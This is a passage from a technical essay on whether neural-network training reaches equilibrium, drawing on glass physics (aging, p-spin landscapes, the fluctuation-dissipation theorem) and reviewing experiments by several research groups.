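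The curvature of the energy surface explains the first of those numbers. At a stationary point with energy $e$ per variable, the matrix of second derivatives is a large random symmetric matrix plus a constant, $-3e$, along the diagonal. The eigenvalues of such a random matrix follow a semicircle, as Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023) derive in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*. Here the semicircle has radius $2\sqrt3$, so the smallest curvature is

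$$-3e - 2\sqrt3,$$

which is zero at $e = -2/\sqrt3 \approx -1.155$. Above this energy, typical stationary points are saddles with some directions leading down, and below it they are minima.

As the system descends, fewer directions lead downhill, and those that remain are less steep. Movement along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ takes about $1/\lambda$ in time, and at the threshold the curvatures extend down to zero. In a system of a million variables, about 600 directions have less than 1% of the average curvature. These nearly flat directions slow the descent before the system meets any barrier. Barriers matter only for descending below the threshold, where their height grows in proportion to $M$ and crossing them takes exponentially long.

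The $p$-spin model shows that a loss can level off at a value that looks final and is reproducible from run to run, yet is not the equilibrium value. It does not prove that neural networks stall, because they differ from the model in two ways. Their data contain a pattern to learn, and overparameterised networks can usually reach almost zero training loss, whereas the model levels off slightly above its lowest energy.

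### Which limit comes first

In the glass, the final energy depends on whether $M$ or the time goes to infinity first. If $M$ does, gradient descent ends at an energy of $-1.155$. If the time does, at a fixed $M$ and a small positive temperature, the system eventually crosses every barrier and reaches equilibrium.

Vanishing noise creates the same problem in a system of any size. Suppose one weight has two equally wide wells, and the right well is deeper by 0.0002. At $T = 1/50{,}000$, the Gibbs distribution puts about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as much probability in the right well as in the left, and the right well's probability approaches 1 as $T$ falls to zero. But if half of all runs start in each well and the barrier is 0.001 high, the runs will still be divided almost equally after a million steps at this temperature, and at lower temperatures they are even less likely to move.

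*Phase Transitions in Attention* faces this problem when it compares a Bayesian theory with trained networks. Each network receives a sequence of random tokens and must copy the previous token at each position. It has a single attention layer, which sets how much each position draws on every other. The theory finds the attention pattern with the highest posterior probability for a given number of training sequences. With softmax attention, the standard kind, this pattern jumps at about 300 sequences from attending to all positions equally to attending only to the previous one, while with linear attention, a simplified kind, the change is gradual.

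Networks trained with Adam matched these predictions, but the theory and the training take the limits in opposite orders. In the theory, Langevin dynamics reaches its stationary distribution before the noise shrinks. Training runs for a long time with almost no noise from the start, so it can get stuck in a poor minimum. The researchers therefore trained several networks at each dataset size and reported only the runs that had reached the global minimum. For linear attention, the agreement shows that the theory describes the best runs, but not how often an ordinary run reaches the global minimum, which is what matters for posterior sampling.

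With softmax attention, every run reached the global minimum, so none had to be discarded. This happened even though the theory gives two competing minima near the jump, where some runs would be expected to get trapped. The theory's minima are over attention patterns, after averaging over all the weights that produce each pattern. Training moves through the weights themselves, where there may be a path around the barrier between the two minima.

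### Outputs that settle before the weights

A network's weights can fail to equilibrate because there are too many equivalent ways to order its hidden units. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, and all the orderings have equal probability under the posterior. A layer of 1,024 units has about $10^{2640}$ orderings. No training run could visit more than a tiny fraction of them, but this doesn't affect the network's predictions.

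Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, proposed that the outputs of many networks do equilibrate, and quickly. They studied scale-invariant networks like those in the ideal-gas analogy, where noise lengthens the weight vector, weight decay of strength $\gamma$ shortens it, and the length only sets how far each step turns it. If $G$ is the squared length and $s$ the total variance of the mini-batch noise at unit length, then per step

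$$\frac{dG}{dk} = -2\eta\gamma\,G + \frac{\eta^2 s}{G}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \frac{d(G^2)}{dk} = -4\eta\gamma\,G^2 + 2\eta^2 s.$$

If $s$ is roughly constant, as in their experiments, $G^2$ approaches its final value exponentially, over about $1/(4\eta\gamma)$ steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, that is 5,000 steps, or 13 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

The fast equilibrium conjecture says that if two collections of networks start from different distributions and are trained with the same $\eta$ and $\gamma$, the distribution of the output on any given input should be almost the same in both after a number of steps of order $1/(\eta\gamma)$. In the strong form, this remains true if both collections then go through the same further training. The conjecture excludes pathological starts, such as networks in which every unit is dead. By contrast, the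 usual bound on the time the weights take to reach equilibrium grows exponentially in $1/\eta$.

Li and colleagues first checked that the weights had not equilibrated. They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for thousands of epochs and compared its weights at different times. The distance between two snapshots kept growing with the time between them. If the weights had settled around one minimum, the distance would have levelled off. Averaging any two snapshots of the same run raised the test accuracy by about 2%, but earlier studies had found no gain from averaging networks trained from different initial weights. The averaging results are weaker evidence than the growing distance, because two runs can learn the same function with their units in different orders, and averaging their weights would then still fail.

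Their closest test of the conjecture used a small convolutional network on MNIST. They trained 500 copies under each of three schedules, which had different learning rates and weight decay at first but the same product $\eta\gamma$ from epoch 81. From then on the average training and test errors were nearly identical, and they remained so after a final phase with a lower learning rate and no weight decay. They also compared how often each schedule's networks predicted each class for each test image. The measured difference kept shrinking as they added runs, as it should if the true difference is zero, but 500 runs are too few to rule out a small difference. For an image that both schedules get wrong 10% of the time, chance alone produces an apparent gap of about 1.5 percentage points.

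On CIFAR-10, five random schedules in the first 500 epochs led to similar accuracy and weight length once the settings were equal, and all five runs later reached a best test accuracy of about 95%. To measure the time-scale, the researchers let a VGG16 image classifier settle, then divided its learning rate by 10 and multiplied its weight decay by 10. This leaves $\eta\gamma$ unchanged but cuts the size of each turn by a factor of ten. The recovery time was almost proportional to $1/(\eta\gamma)$. But the change disturbs the length of the weight vector, and the equation for $G^2$ already predicts this recovery time for the length. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether training would erase the effect of starting in a different region of weight space.

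In 2022, Li, Wang and Yu proved the conjecture for small $\eta\gamma$ in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*. The proof mainly assumes that the minima form a single connected set and that the noise reaches every direction. The first assumption removes the barriers that make Langevin dynamics slow, and the second fails for mini-batch noise when there are more weights than training examples.

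Even if the conjecture holds for real networks, it covers each input separately. Two collections of networks can have the same distribution of predictions on every image and still differ in which mistakes occur together, so they need not have the same distribution over functions. The conjecture also doesn't imply that the shared distribution is the posterior. The shared distribution depends on $\eta\gamma$, since networks that had settled at a smaller product ended with higher test accuracy after the final drop in learning rate. The posterior over functions in a scale-invariant network depends on neither $\eta$ nor $\gamma$, so the two could agree only at special values of the product, if at all.

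### A solvable network that does not stall

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) analyzes a model in which long training and equilibrium appear to give the same answer. A "student" network learns from labels produced by a "teacher" network of the same type. Each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs, so the student's function depends on its weight matrix $W$ only through the product $Z = WW^\top$. The number of hidden units grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$, and the number of examples grows as $d^2$.

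In the limit of large $d$, the training data act on the weights through a random force and a memory of the path so far. To find where Langevin dynamics settles, Martin and colleagues make two assumptions: that the statistics of the process depend only on differences in time, and that the force and the memory obey the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. They then obtain a Gibbs distribution whose effective loss is proportional to

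$$\big\|\,WW^\top - Z^* - \sqrt{\xi}\,\mathcal{G}\,\big\|^2$$

plus the weight-decay penalty. Here $Z^*$ is the teacher's matrix, $\mathcal{G}$ is a random symmetric matrix, and $\xi$ measures how much the finite dataset and noisy labels blur the teacher. At a suitable temperature, this distribution matches the Bayes-optimal posterior that Maillard and colleagues had derived for the same problem in 2024 without considering training at all.

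Here too, the order of limits doesn't matter, since lowering the temperature of the stationary distribution to zero gives the same equations as running noiseless gradient descent for a long time. The two agree because every local minimum of the effective loss is also a global one, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

The two assumptions, however, are properties of equilibrium, so the calculation shows what equilibrium would look like and that it would be Bayes-optimal, but not that training reaches it. The evidence that training does so comes from simulations, where the final errors and the eigenvalues of $Z$ under gradient descent agree closely with the theory over a wide range of settings. The researchers infer from this agreement that the model does not age like a glass. The comparisons test the noiseless limit, so they support the Bayes-optimal result at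 positive temperature only indirectly.

Nearly flat directions slow this model down too, although the network, unlike the glass, is approaching the right answer. For large $d$, the squared distance from the final solution shrinks as $t^{-3}$ if the student is wide enough and as $t^{-1}$ if it isn't. Reducing the squared distance a thousandfold therefore takes ten times as long in the first case and a thousand times as long in the second.

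### Low loss without the Gibbs distribution

Training can also reach a low loss long before it could have sampled the Gibbs distribution. Tsipory and colleagues prove this for Langevin dynamics with weight decay, on networks with smooth activation functions and squared error. They draw the starting weights from a Gaussian $p_0$ and match the weight decay to it, so the stationary distribution is $p_\infty \propto p_0\,e^{-L/T}$.

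Their method relies on a form of the second law of thermodynamics: the KL divergence from the stationary distribution never increases. A simple version shows how this helps. If $p_t$ is the distribution at time $t$ and $\langle L\rangle_t$ its mean loss, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_\infty) = \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_0) + \frac{\langle L\rangle_t}{T} + \text{constant}.$$

At time zero the first term on the right is zero. Since the left side can't increase,

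$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_0) \le \frac{\langle L\rangle_0 - \langle L\rangle_t}{T}.$$

The distribution can therefore move only a limited distance from where it started, however long training lasts, so an event that is rare enough at the start stays rare throughout.

Training could stall at a high loss if the errors form a pattern that small changes to the weights can barely correct, because the gradient could then be tiny. In a random network, the probability of this falls exponentially with the width. A sufficiently wide network almost never encounters it, and its mean loss falls exponentially towards a floor. The rate at which the loss falls doesn't depend on the temperature, whereas proofs that go through the Gibbs distribution involve an exponential slowdown. The weights also don't have to stay near their starting values. In experiments with a one-hidden-layer network, noise changed the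 network's derivatives substantially, and the loss levelled off at a height proportional to the temperature.

The theorem applies only to very wide networks. Ignoring logarithms, a fixed target loss requires a width of order $N^2$ with one hidden layer and $N^3$ with more, where $N$ is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, $N^2$ is 2.5 billion units. The floor on the loss is of order $NT$ with one hidden layer and $N^2T$ with more, where $T$ is the temperature. For squared error, a posterior that assumes noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the targets has $T = \sigma^2/N$, so these floors are about $\sigma^2$ and $N\sigma^2$. At this temperature, the bound for deep networks is useful only if $\sigma^2$ is far smaller than $1/N$.

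The proof also covers only uniform Gaussian noise, so it doesn't apply to SGD. Within its setting, however, it shows that the weights can still be far from the Gibbs distribution when the mean loss is low and steady, which is often taken as a sign that training has equilibrated. Detecting this requires comparing the network at two different times.

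## Does training show aging, as glasses do?

Physicists compare a glass at two times to find out whether it has settled, because its energy can look steady while its atoms are slowly rearranging. If the glass is aging, its atoms move less in a given time the older it is. Neural networks age too, at least while their loss is falling. It is less clear whether they keep aging afterwards, and whether the cause is the same as in a glass.

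### Displacement between two times

Suppose we train a network for $t_w$ steps, the waiting time, save its weights, and then train it for $t$ more steps. With $M$ weights, the mean-square displacement over the second period is

$$\Delta(t_w, t_w+t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[\theta_i(t_w+t)-\theta_i(t_w)\big]^2.$$

If training is stationary, the mean squared displacement of the weights between times $t_w$ and $t_w+t$ depends on $t$ but not on the waiting time $t_w$. For example, a single weight that has settled in a bowl of curvature $\lambda$ under Langevin dynamics at temperature $T$ has a mean squared displacement of $\tfrac{2T}{\lambda}(1-e^{-\lambda t})$. If training ages, the displacement takes longer to grow when $t_w$ is larger.

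The slowdown can be measured by the time $t^*$ a system takes to move a fixed distance after a waiting time $t_w$. Many glass models follow $t^* \propto t_w^{\mu}$. When $\mu = 1$, called simple aging, a system twice as old takes twice as long to move that distance. When $\mu < 1$, called subaging, it takes less than twice as long. In the $p$-spin glass, the displacement curves for different waiting times first rise together to a plateau, and older systems stay there longer. Martin and colleagues include a similar separation of time-scales in an aging version of their theory, treating the slow variables as frozen while the fast ones settle.

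Aging rules out a stationary distribution over the period measured, but the absence of aging doesn't prove equilibrium. A weight that diffuses freely where the loss is flat has a mean squared displacement of $2Dt$ over a time $t$, whatever the waiting time, yet it never reaches a stationary distribution. The rotating cloud from the first section doesn't age either, although it violates detailed balance.

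### Aging while the loss falls

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) measured this displacement in four image classifiers trained by SGD at a constant learning rate. The classifiers were a convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, a fully connected network with about 90,000, a ResNet-18 with about 20 million, and a "toy" network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units. They report 300 million weights for the toy network, although 10,000 units connected to a 32-by-32 colour image would have only about 30 million. Most runs continued long after the network had classified every training image correctly.

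They found three regimes:

1. At first the loss barely changes, and the displacement curves for different waiting times coincide.
2. The loss then falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. In this regime the network ages, taking longer to move a given distance the longer it has trained.
3. Once the loss is close to zero, the characteristic time stops growing.

The third regime is only nearly stationary, because the mini-batch noise changes as the weights move. To account for this, the researchers divided each curve by $D(t_w)$, the variance of the gradient across examples, averaged over the weights, at the waiting time $t_w$. The late curves then nearly coincided, and at first they rose in proportion to $t$, as in diffusion. This suggests that the weights diffuse along the bottom of the loss surface in a similar way at different times, but it doesn't show that they have a stationary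 distribution, because diffusing weights can keep moving away from where they started.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues argue that the slowdown comes from a growing number of flat directions rather than from barriers. The networks reached almost zero loss in runs that would have been far too short for them to cross high barriers. The toy network also aged, although it resembles a model that provably has no bad local minima when its hidden layer is wide enough.

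The evidence for the third regime is weaker for larger networks. The ResNet-18 runs were too short to reach it fully. Deeper and wider residual networks had displacement curves with the slope of diffusion, but these curves coincided less well than those of ResNet-18. The researchers acknowledge this and attribute it to the noise correction, which uses the noise at the waiting time, so it works only while the noise has changed little. They may be right, but they didn't test a better correction, so whether these networks become stationary remains open.

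When they cut the toy network's hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, the network could no longer fit the data, and its loss levelled off well above zero. Its displacement curves looked like those of a glass, in that they rose together at short times and their later rise depended on age. The researchers conjectured two phases, an easy one for overparameterised networks and a glassy one for underparameterised networks, which have too few weights to fit every example.

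Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (2022), in *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, looked more closely at the second phase. They trained networks of about 70 weights to predict the final arrangement of three atoms from 1,000 examples. Networks with one, two and three hidden layers subaged in much the same way, although earlier work had found about 10, 1,000 and 10,000 local minima in their respective losses. On MNIST, networks of several widths had a common exponent of $\mu = 0.709 \pm 0.017$, so doubling the waiting time multiplied $t^*$ by about 1.6.

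They also trained a chain with three hidden layers of one neuron each. In a day-long search, they found only one pair of minima in its loss, but the displacement still depended on the waiting time in a similar way. Curves that look like aging can therefore appear without many competing minima.

### Aging without a glass

Aging curves can appear even without a loss surface. Suppose the weights simply diffuse and the strength of the diffusion falls with training time $s$ as $D_0/s$. The expected displacement is then

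$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t) = \int_{t_w}^{t_w+t}\frac{2D_0}{s}\,ds = 2D_0\log\!\left(1+\frac{t}{t_w}\right).$$

The displacement depends only on the ratio $t/t_w$, so the time to reach any fixed displacement is proportional to $t_w$. This is simple aging, and it occurs here without barriers, minima or memory.

A common learning-rate schedule, $1/\sqrt{s}$, makes the diffusion strength fall as $1/s$ if the gradient noise is steady, because each SGD step adds variance proportional to the square of the learning rate. The diffusion strength can also fall as $1/s$ at a constant learning rate. With squared error, the gradient on one example is the network's error on that example times the derivative of its output. If those derivatives stay about the same size, the noise variance is roughly proportional to the loss, so it falls as $1/s$ when the loss does.

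Noise that falls more slowly, as $s^{-a}$ with $a$ below 1, mimics subaging. For $t$ much shorter than $t_w$, the displacement is about $2D_0\,t/t_w^{a}$, so $t^*$ grows as $t_w^{a}$. For $t$ much longer than $t_w$, the waiting time hardly matters, and the curves for different waiting times approach each other. Herrera Segura and colleagues saw this at long times and noted that standard glass models have no equivalent. Noise falling as $s^{-0.71}$ would reproduce both this behavior and their exponent. They did not correct for changes in the noise, so falling noise remains a possible explanation for their curves.

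A loss with a single flat minimum can produce aging without noise. For one weight with loss $w^4/4$, gradient descent obeys $dw/ds = -w^3$, where $s$ is training time, so $w \approx 1/\sqrt{2s}$ after a long time. Halving the remaining distance to the minimum then takes three times as long as training has already run. This is the kind of slowdown that Baity-Jesi and colleagues have in mind.

In all these examples the process isn't stationary, so the measured aging is real, but it doesn't show that the loss surface is glassy. The distinction matters for sampling, because holding the noise constant would end the aging if falling noise causes it, while a glass would go on aging even then.

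### Aging at constant noise

In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025) first used SGD to lower the loss quickly, then switched to Langevin dynamics to avoid the problem of changing noise. They trained networks with six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with each image compressed to ten numbers.

They measured an overlap instead of the mean-square displacement. The overlap is the share of weights within a small distance $\epsilon$ of their values at the waiting time. The characteristic time $\tau_{90}$ is how long the overlap takes to fall to 90%. They compared waiting times from 20,000 to 150,000 steps, using about 50 random starts.

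At low temperature, $\tau_{90}$ grew with the waiting time in underparameterised networks, and more strongly in networks with weight decay. Neither kind aged at higher temperatures. Overparameterised networks without weight decay did not age at all. None of the networks showed the plateau seen in glasses, where motion pauses before resuming, and their relaxation times did not diverge at any temperature above zero.

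Kerr Winter and Janssen show aging at temperatures far below the posterior's, if we treat their loss as a negative log-likelihood. They scale the noise so that the posterior's temperature of $1/N$ corresponds to $T = 1$ in their units. Networks with weight decay aged at $T = 10^{-6}$, a million times colder than the posterior, and underparameterised networks aged at $T = 10^{-4}$, ten thousand times colder.

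The absence of aging at higher temperatures doesn't show that the posterior equilibrates quickly, because $\epsilon$ was very small. In the networks with weight decay, it was 1/300 of the standard deviation of the weights. At high temperature, noise moves a weight that far before the slope of the loss has much effect, and free diffusion never ages. A weight could move farther than $\epsilon$ within a few steps and still take far longer than any run to explore its full range.

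The choice of $\epsilon$ also affects the comparison between kinds of network. Noise moves the weights a distance $\epsilon$ in a time proportional to $\epsilon^2$, while a steady slope takes a time proportional to $\epsilon$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ makes noise more important and aging harder to see. For overparameterised networks, $\epsilon$ was only 1/6,000 of the weights' standard deviation. This small value probably doesn't explain the missing aging, though. In one test, changing $\epsilon$ by a factor of 50 shifted the temperature at which noise takes over by only about a factor of ten, and the researchers tested the overparameterised networks at temperatures as low as $T = 10^{-10}$. Without noise these networks hardly moved, which suggests that the slopes had almost vanished.

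### Near the threshold

In *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, Hertz and Tyrcha (2025) kept SGD and improved the correction for its noise. They trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, to predict the next chord in 80 Bach chorales. The networks had two hidden layers of 30, 68 or 90 units, which put them below, near and above the width needed to fit the training data.

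Instead of dividing the whole displacement by the noise at the waiting time, they divided each increase in displacement by the noise variance $\Gamma$ at that moment and added up the results:

$$\tilde\Delta(t_w,t_w+t) = \int_0^t \frac{1}{\Gamma(t_w+t')}\,\frac{\partial \Delta(t_w,t_w+t')}{\partial t'}\,dt'.$$

If the weights only diffuse, this gives a straight line with the same slope at every waiting time, no matter how the noise changes. It would therefore remove the false aging in the $1/s$ example.

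At width 30 the aging remained after the correction. For waiting times from 200,000 to 3.2 million steps, the curves nearly coincided when plotted against $t/t_w$, as simple aging predicts. $\Gamma$ mostly rose during training, so falling noise can't have caused the aging. At width 68 only the curve for the longest waiting time differed from the others. At width 90 the curves for the two longest waiting times no longer matched the others, starting around when the loss approached its floor. Hertz and Tyrcha interpret this as the end of aging.

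This is the best evidence that underparameterised networks age under SGD for reasons other than changing noise, but it comes from a single run at each width. The correction also assumes that noise drives the motion. If the weights were drifting steadily downhill, their displacement would not depend on the noise, and dividing it by a rising $\Gamma$ would lower the later curves, which would look like aging. The measured curves are evidence against steady drift, because at short times they rose roughly as $t^{0.7}$, and steady drift would make them rise as $t^2$.

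### Do the experiments conflict?

| Study | Training noise | Underparameterised | Overparameterised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baity-Jesi and colleagues | Mini-batch | Ages | Ages until the loss nears zero |
| Herrera Segura and colleagues | Mini-batch | Subages | Not tested |
| Kerr Winter and Janssen | Constant Gaussian | Ages at low temperature | Doesn't age |
| Hertz and Tyrcha | Mini-batch, corrected for changes | Ages | Ages until the loss nears its floor |

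The timing of the measurements explains most of the apparent contradiction in the overparameterised column. Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw aging during the descent, whereas Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring at least 20,000 steps after the descent had finished. The studies agree that aging stops, or nearly stops, once an overparameterised network has fitted its data.

Another apparent conflict comes from terminology. Hertz and Tyrcha found that curves for different waiting times coincide at short times. They compare this with the "caging" they attribute to Kerr Winter and Janssen, who report no caging. Caging means that motion pauses at a plateau, but curves can coincide at short times without a plateau if the fastest motion doesn't depend on age.

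Baity-Jesi and colleagues noticed no significant difference when they added explicit regularisation, whereas Kerr Winter and Janssen saw the strongest aging in networks with weight decay. Definitions don't explain this disagreement, but the strength of the penalty may. Kerr Winter and Janssen used a strong one, about a third of the strength at which all the weights shrink to zero, so the two results may apply to different ranges of strength. The disagreement matters because a network without weight decay may stop aging only because it is diffusing along valleys that a Gaussian prior would close off.

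### Layers and transformers

An average over all the weights can hide parts of a network that haven't settled. Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, trained a network on MNIST by simulating it as a physical system at a fixed low temperature, with both weights and neuron activities free to move. In a ten-layer network with ten units per layer, correlations over the whole network stopped depending on the waiting time after about 10,000 time units, as they would in equilibrium, although only the central layers had equilibrated. In layers near the input and output, correlations decayed so slowly that the researchers couldn't measure a relaxation time within 500,000 units. This model differs from SGD in its noise and in letting neuron activities move as well as weights, but averaging over all the weights could be misleading in any network.

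Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement on a transformer in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute $(x^2+y) \bmod 67$. On this task the network fits the training data early and generalises much later, a delay known as grokking. They used AdamW on the full training set and added very weak Gaussian noise to the weights. At each waiting time they made copies of the network, trained them with independent noise, and measured the correlation between the copies' weights.

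Copies made at the start of training diverged, levelled off and then diverged further. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost perfectly correlated for a long time. Chan and colleagues interpret this as aging. But copies trained on a simple bowl-shaped loss also stay together, because the slope keeps pulling them towards the same minimum. The result shows that small disturbances matter more early in training than later, but it doesn't show that the network is a glass. Chan and colleagues also warn that slow movement alone could come from a falling learning rate.

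Their intervention is more informative. They randomly swapped some weights within each layer whenever the path became nearly straight, and the network generalised after about 650 epochs instead of the roughly 3,000 it took with ordinary AdamW. Strong Gaussian noise also sped up generalisation. With ordinary AdamW, the network had therefore been far from its eventual state for thousands of epochs, even though it already fitted the training data almost perfectly. The task was small and artificial and had no mini-batch noise, so we can't infer from it how long a language model trained by SGD would take to settle.

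### A test for a working network

A convincing test would combine the best features of these experiments:

1. **Keep the settings constant.** Fix the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Plain SGD is easier to interpret than Adam.
2. **Use widely spaced waiting times.** Save the network at, for example, 10,000, 30,000, 100,000, 300,000 and 1,000,000 steps, and follow each copy for at least three times its waiting time. Repeat this from several random starts.
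3. **Track the noise.** Measure the gradient variance throughout, and plot the displacement both with and without Hertz and Tyrcha's correction.
4. **Measure outputs as well as weights.** Record how far the outputs on a fixed set of test inputs move between the same pairs of times. Measure the weights separately in each layer.
5. **Run SGLD as a control.** Start it from the same saved networks, with steps small enough for the added noise to dominate the mini-batch noise. Use the posterior's temperature of $1/N$, and also a temperature that gives the same training loss as SGD. Changing the noise disturbs the network, so the waiting time has to start again at the switch.
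6. **Compare independent runs.** If one run explores the whole stationary distribution, the mean-square displacement of its outputs should eventually equal the mean-square distance between the outputs of two independent runs. Both are twice the variance.

If the output curves keep shifting to later times as the waiting time grows, training hasn't reached a stationary distribution over functions within the run. That would rule out one long run sampling the posterior, but many runs, each stopped early, might still sample it together. If only the weight curves shift, the distribution over functions may still have settled.

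Using SGLD as a control helps identify the cause of aging. If SGLD also ages, changes in mini-batch noise can't fully explain the aging, and even a method designed to sample the posterior would need a longer run to reach it. If SGLD settles while SGD keeps aging at a similar loss, SGD's own noise is the likely cause.

If none of the curves shift, that is consistent with a stationary distribution but doesn't establish one. A network trapped in one basin can also pass the waiting-time test, but its displacement would level off below the distance between independent runs. With unbounded diffusion, the displacement would eventually exceed that distance, although a short run might not show this. Even a network that passes both checks could have circulating currents, and detecting them requires other tests, such as measuring the network's response to a small push. It could also have settled into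 a distribution with the wrong temperature or shape.

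## Does SGD obey the fluctuation-dissipation theorem?

A waiting-time test compares a network with its own past. Testing the fluctuation-dissipation theorem (FDT) also requires applying a small force to the weights and comparing how far it moves them with how much they move on their own. In equilibrium, one temperature relates the two in every direction. Plain SGD generally violates the FDT because different directions have different temperatures, but it can appear to obey the theorem if one averages over all the weights.

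### The theorem as a straight line

Consider a single weight $\theta$ that fluctuates around zero in a stationary state. Its correlation function is

$$G(t) = \langle \theta(s)\,\theta(s+t)\rangle,$$

written $G$ because $C$ already stands for the noise covariance. It starts at the variance and falls to zero as the weight forgets where it was. As before, each SGD step counts as a time $\eta$.

To measure the response, add $-h\theta$ to the loss from time $s$ onwards, which pushes the weight upwards with a small constant force $h$. The integrated response $\chi(t)$ is the change in the average of $\theta$ after a time $t$, divided by $h$. The rate at which it grows is the response function $R(t)$, which also gives the effect of a brief unit kick after a time $t$. The theorem is

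$$R(t) = -\frac{1}{T}\frac{dG}{dt}, \qquad\text{or, integrated,}\qquad \chi(t) = \frac{G(0)-G(t)}{T}.$$

The easiest proof starts with a constant push $h$ and then removes it. Under the push, the Gibbs distribution is proportional to $e^{-(L-h\theta)/T}$, which for small $h$ is the original density times $1+h\theta/T$. If we remove the push at time zero, the average of $\theta$ at time $t$ is therefore $hG(t)/T$. It started at $hG(0)/T$, so it has fallen by $h[G(0)-G(t)]/T$. Because the responses to small pushes add, a push that has been on for a time $t$ must have raised the average by the same amount.

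For Langevin dynamics in a bowl of curvature $\lambda$, both functions are simple:

$$G(t) = \frac{T}{\lambda}e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \chi(t) = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

Plotting $\chi$ against $G$ gives a straight line of slope $-1/T$. A steeper bowl gives a shorter line with the same slope.

For an aging glass, the plot of response against correlation is a bent line. In Cugliandolo and Kurchan's solution of the $p$-spin model at a temperature of 0.31, about half the dynamical transition temperature, the correlation falls quickly from 1 to a plateau at 0.8, and over that stretch the slope is $-1/0.31$, as in equilibrium. Below the plateau, where the slow rearrangements happen, the slope is a quarter as steep. The fast motion has the temperature of the surroundings, while the slow motion behaves as if its temperature were about 1.24.

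A system that isn't a glass can also produce a bend. The rotating cloud from the first section has exactly the right Gibbs distribution, but it violates the theorem because the rotation carries a pushed weight away from the direction of the push. If the cloud turns through one radian in its relaxation time, the final response is half of what the theorem predicts. A violation therefore rules out equilibrium, but SGD could still be sampling the posterior.

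### Yaida's relations are a different test

Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derived two equations that share the theorem's name but involve no push. Write $g$ for the batch gradient. One step of SGD changes the squared length of the weight vector by

$$\|\theta-\eta g\|^2 - \|\theta\|^2 = -2\eta\,\theta\cdot g + \eta^2\|g\|^2.$$

In a stationary state the average change is zero. With a fresh random batch, the average of $g$ at any given $\theta$ is the full gradient, so

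$$\langle\theta\cdot\nabla L\rangle = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle\|g\|^2\rangle.$$

This is Yaida's first relation. Its derivation uses only stationarity and independent batches, so it holds for steps of any size, noise of any shape and non-convex losses. For the same reason, satisfying it doesn't show that SGD is in equilibrium. SGD on a loss with curvatures 1 and 100 satisfies it even though the temperatures in the two directions differ by a factor of 100. In a scale-invariant network with weight decay, the relation reduces to the balance behind the ideal-gas law, which Itin's simulation satisfied despite having two temperatures and a circulating current.

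Yaida tested the relation on a fully connected network learning MNIST and a convolutional network learning CIFAR-10, with batches of 100 and weight decay of 0.01, averaging each quantity over the second half of the run. At a learning rate of 0.1, the two sides of the relation converged within 100 epochs. They took longer at lower rates. Yaida also used the relation to schedule the learning rate, cutting it by 10% whenever the two sides agreed to within 1%. The networks reached about the same accuracy as with a schedule fixed in advance.

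Yaida cautions that the relation is necessary for stationarity but not sufficient, and the way the experiment measures it shows how weak a test it is. The left side uses the batch gradient in place of the full one. For SGD without momentum, adding up the changes in squared length over $n$ steps then gives

$$\overline{\theta\cdot g} - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\overline{\|g\|^2} = \frac{\|\theta_{\text{start}}\|^2-\|\theta_{\text{end}}\|^2}{2\eta n},$$

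where the bars are averages over the run. This is an identity, true of any run whether or not it is stationary. The two averages agree when the length of the weight vector has nearly stopped changing, and a system can age indefinitely at constant length, as the $p$-spin glass does on its sphere. Agreement is a sensible signal for lowering the learning rate, but it says very little about the distribution of the weights.

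The second relation comes from applying the same argument to the loss instead of the squared length. For small steps it is

$$\langle\|\nabla L\|^2\rangle \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\langle \mathrm{tr}(A\,gg^\top)\big\rangle,$$

where $A$ is the Hessian. In a quadratic bowl with constant noise, the left side should be proportional to a small learning rate. Yaida found this for the MNIST network up to a rate of about 0.01, but the CIFAR-10 network deviated from it even near 0.001. This is useful evidence about the covariance equation of Mandt and colleagues, which assumes such a bowl: for the convolutional network, the assumption fails at all but very low learning rates.

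Yaida adds that a stationary state can depend on the history of training. At a low learning rate, each of several minima may have its own stationary distribution, and these may merge as the rate rises. Finding that the relation holds in one of them gives no information about the others.

### A straight line out of equilibrium

Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the correlation and response functions directly, whereas the theory of Martin and colleagues assumes that the theorem holds at long times. Mignacco and Urbani studied a single-layer network that separates two Gaussian clouds of points in a very high-dimensional space. In the limit of infinite dimension, dynamical mean-field theory reduces training to equations for a few functions of two times, including the correlation and the response averaged over all the weights.

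When there is too much data for any set of weights to fit every example, the loss has a single minimum and SGD settles into a steady state around it. With six examples per weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches averaging a tenth of the data, the plot of response against correlation was a straight line, with an effective temperature of 0.015. At small learning rates, the temperature rose in proportion to the learning rate.

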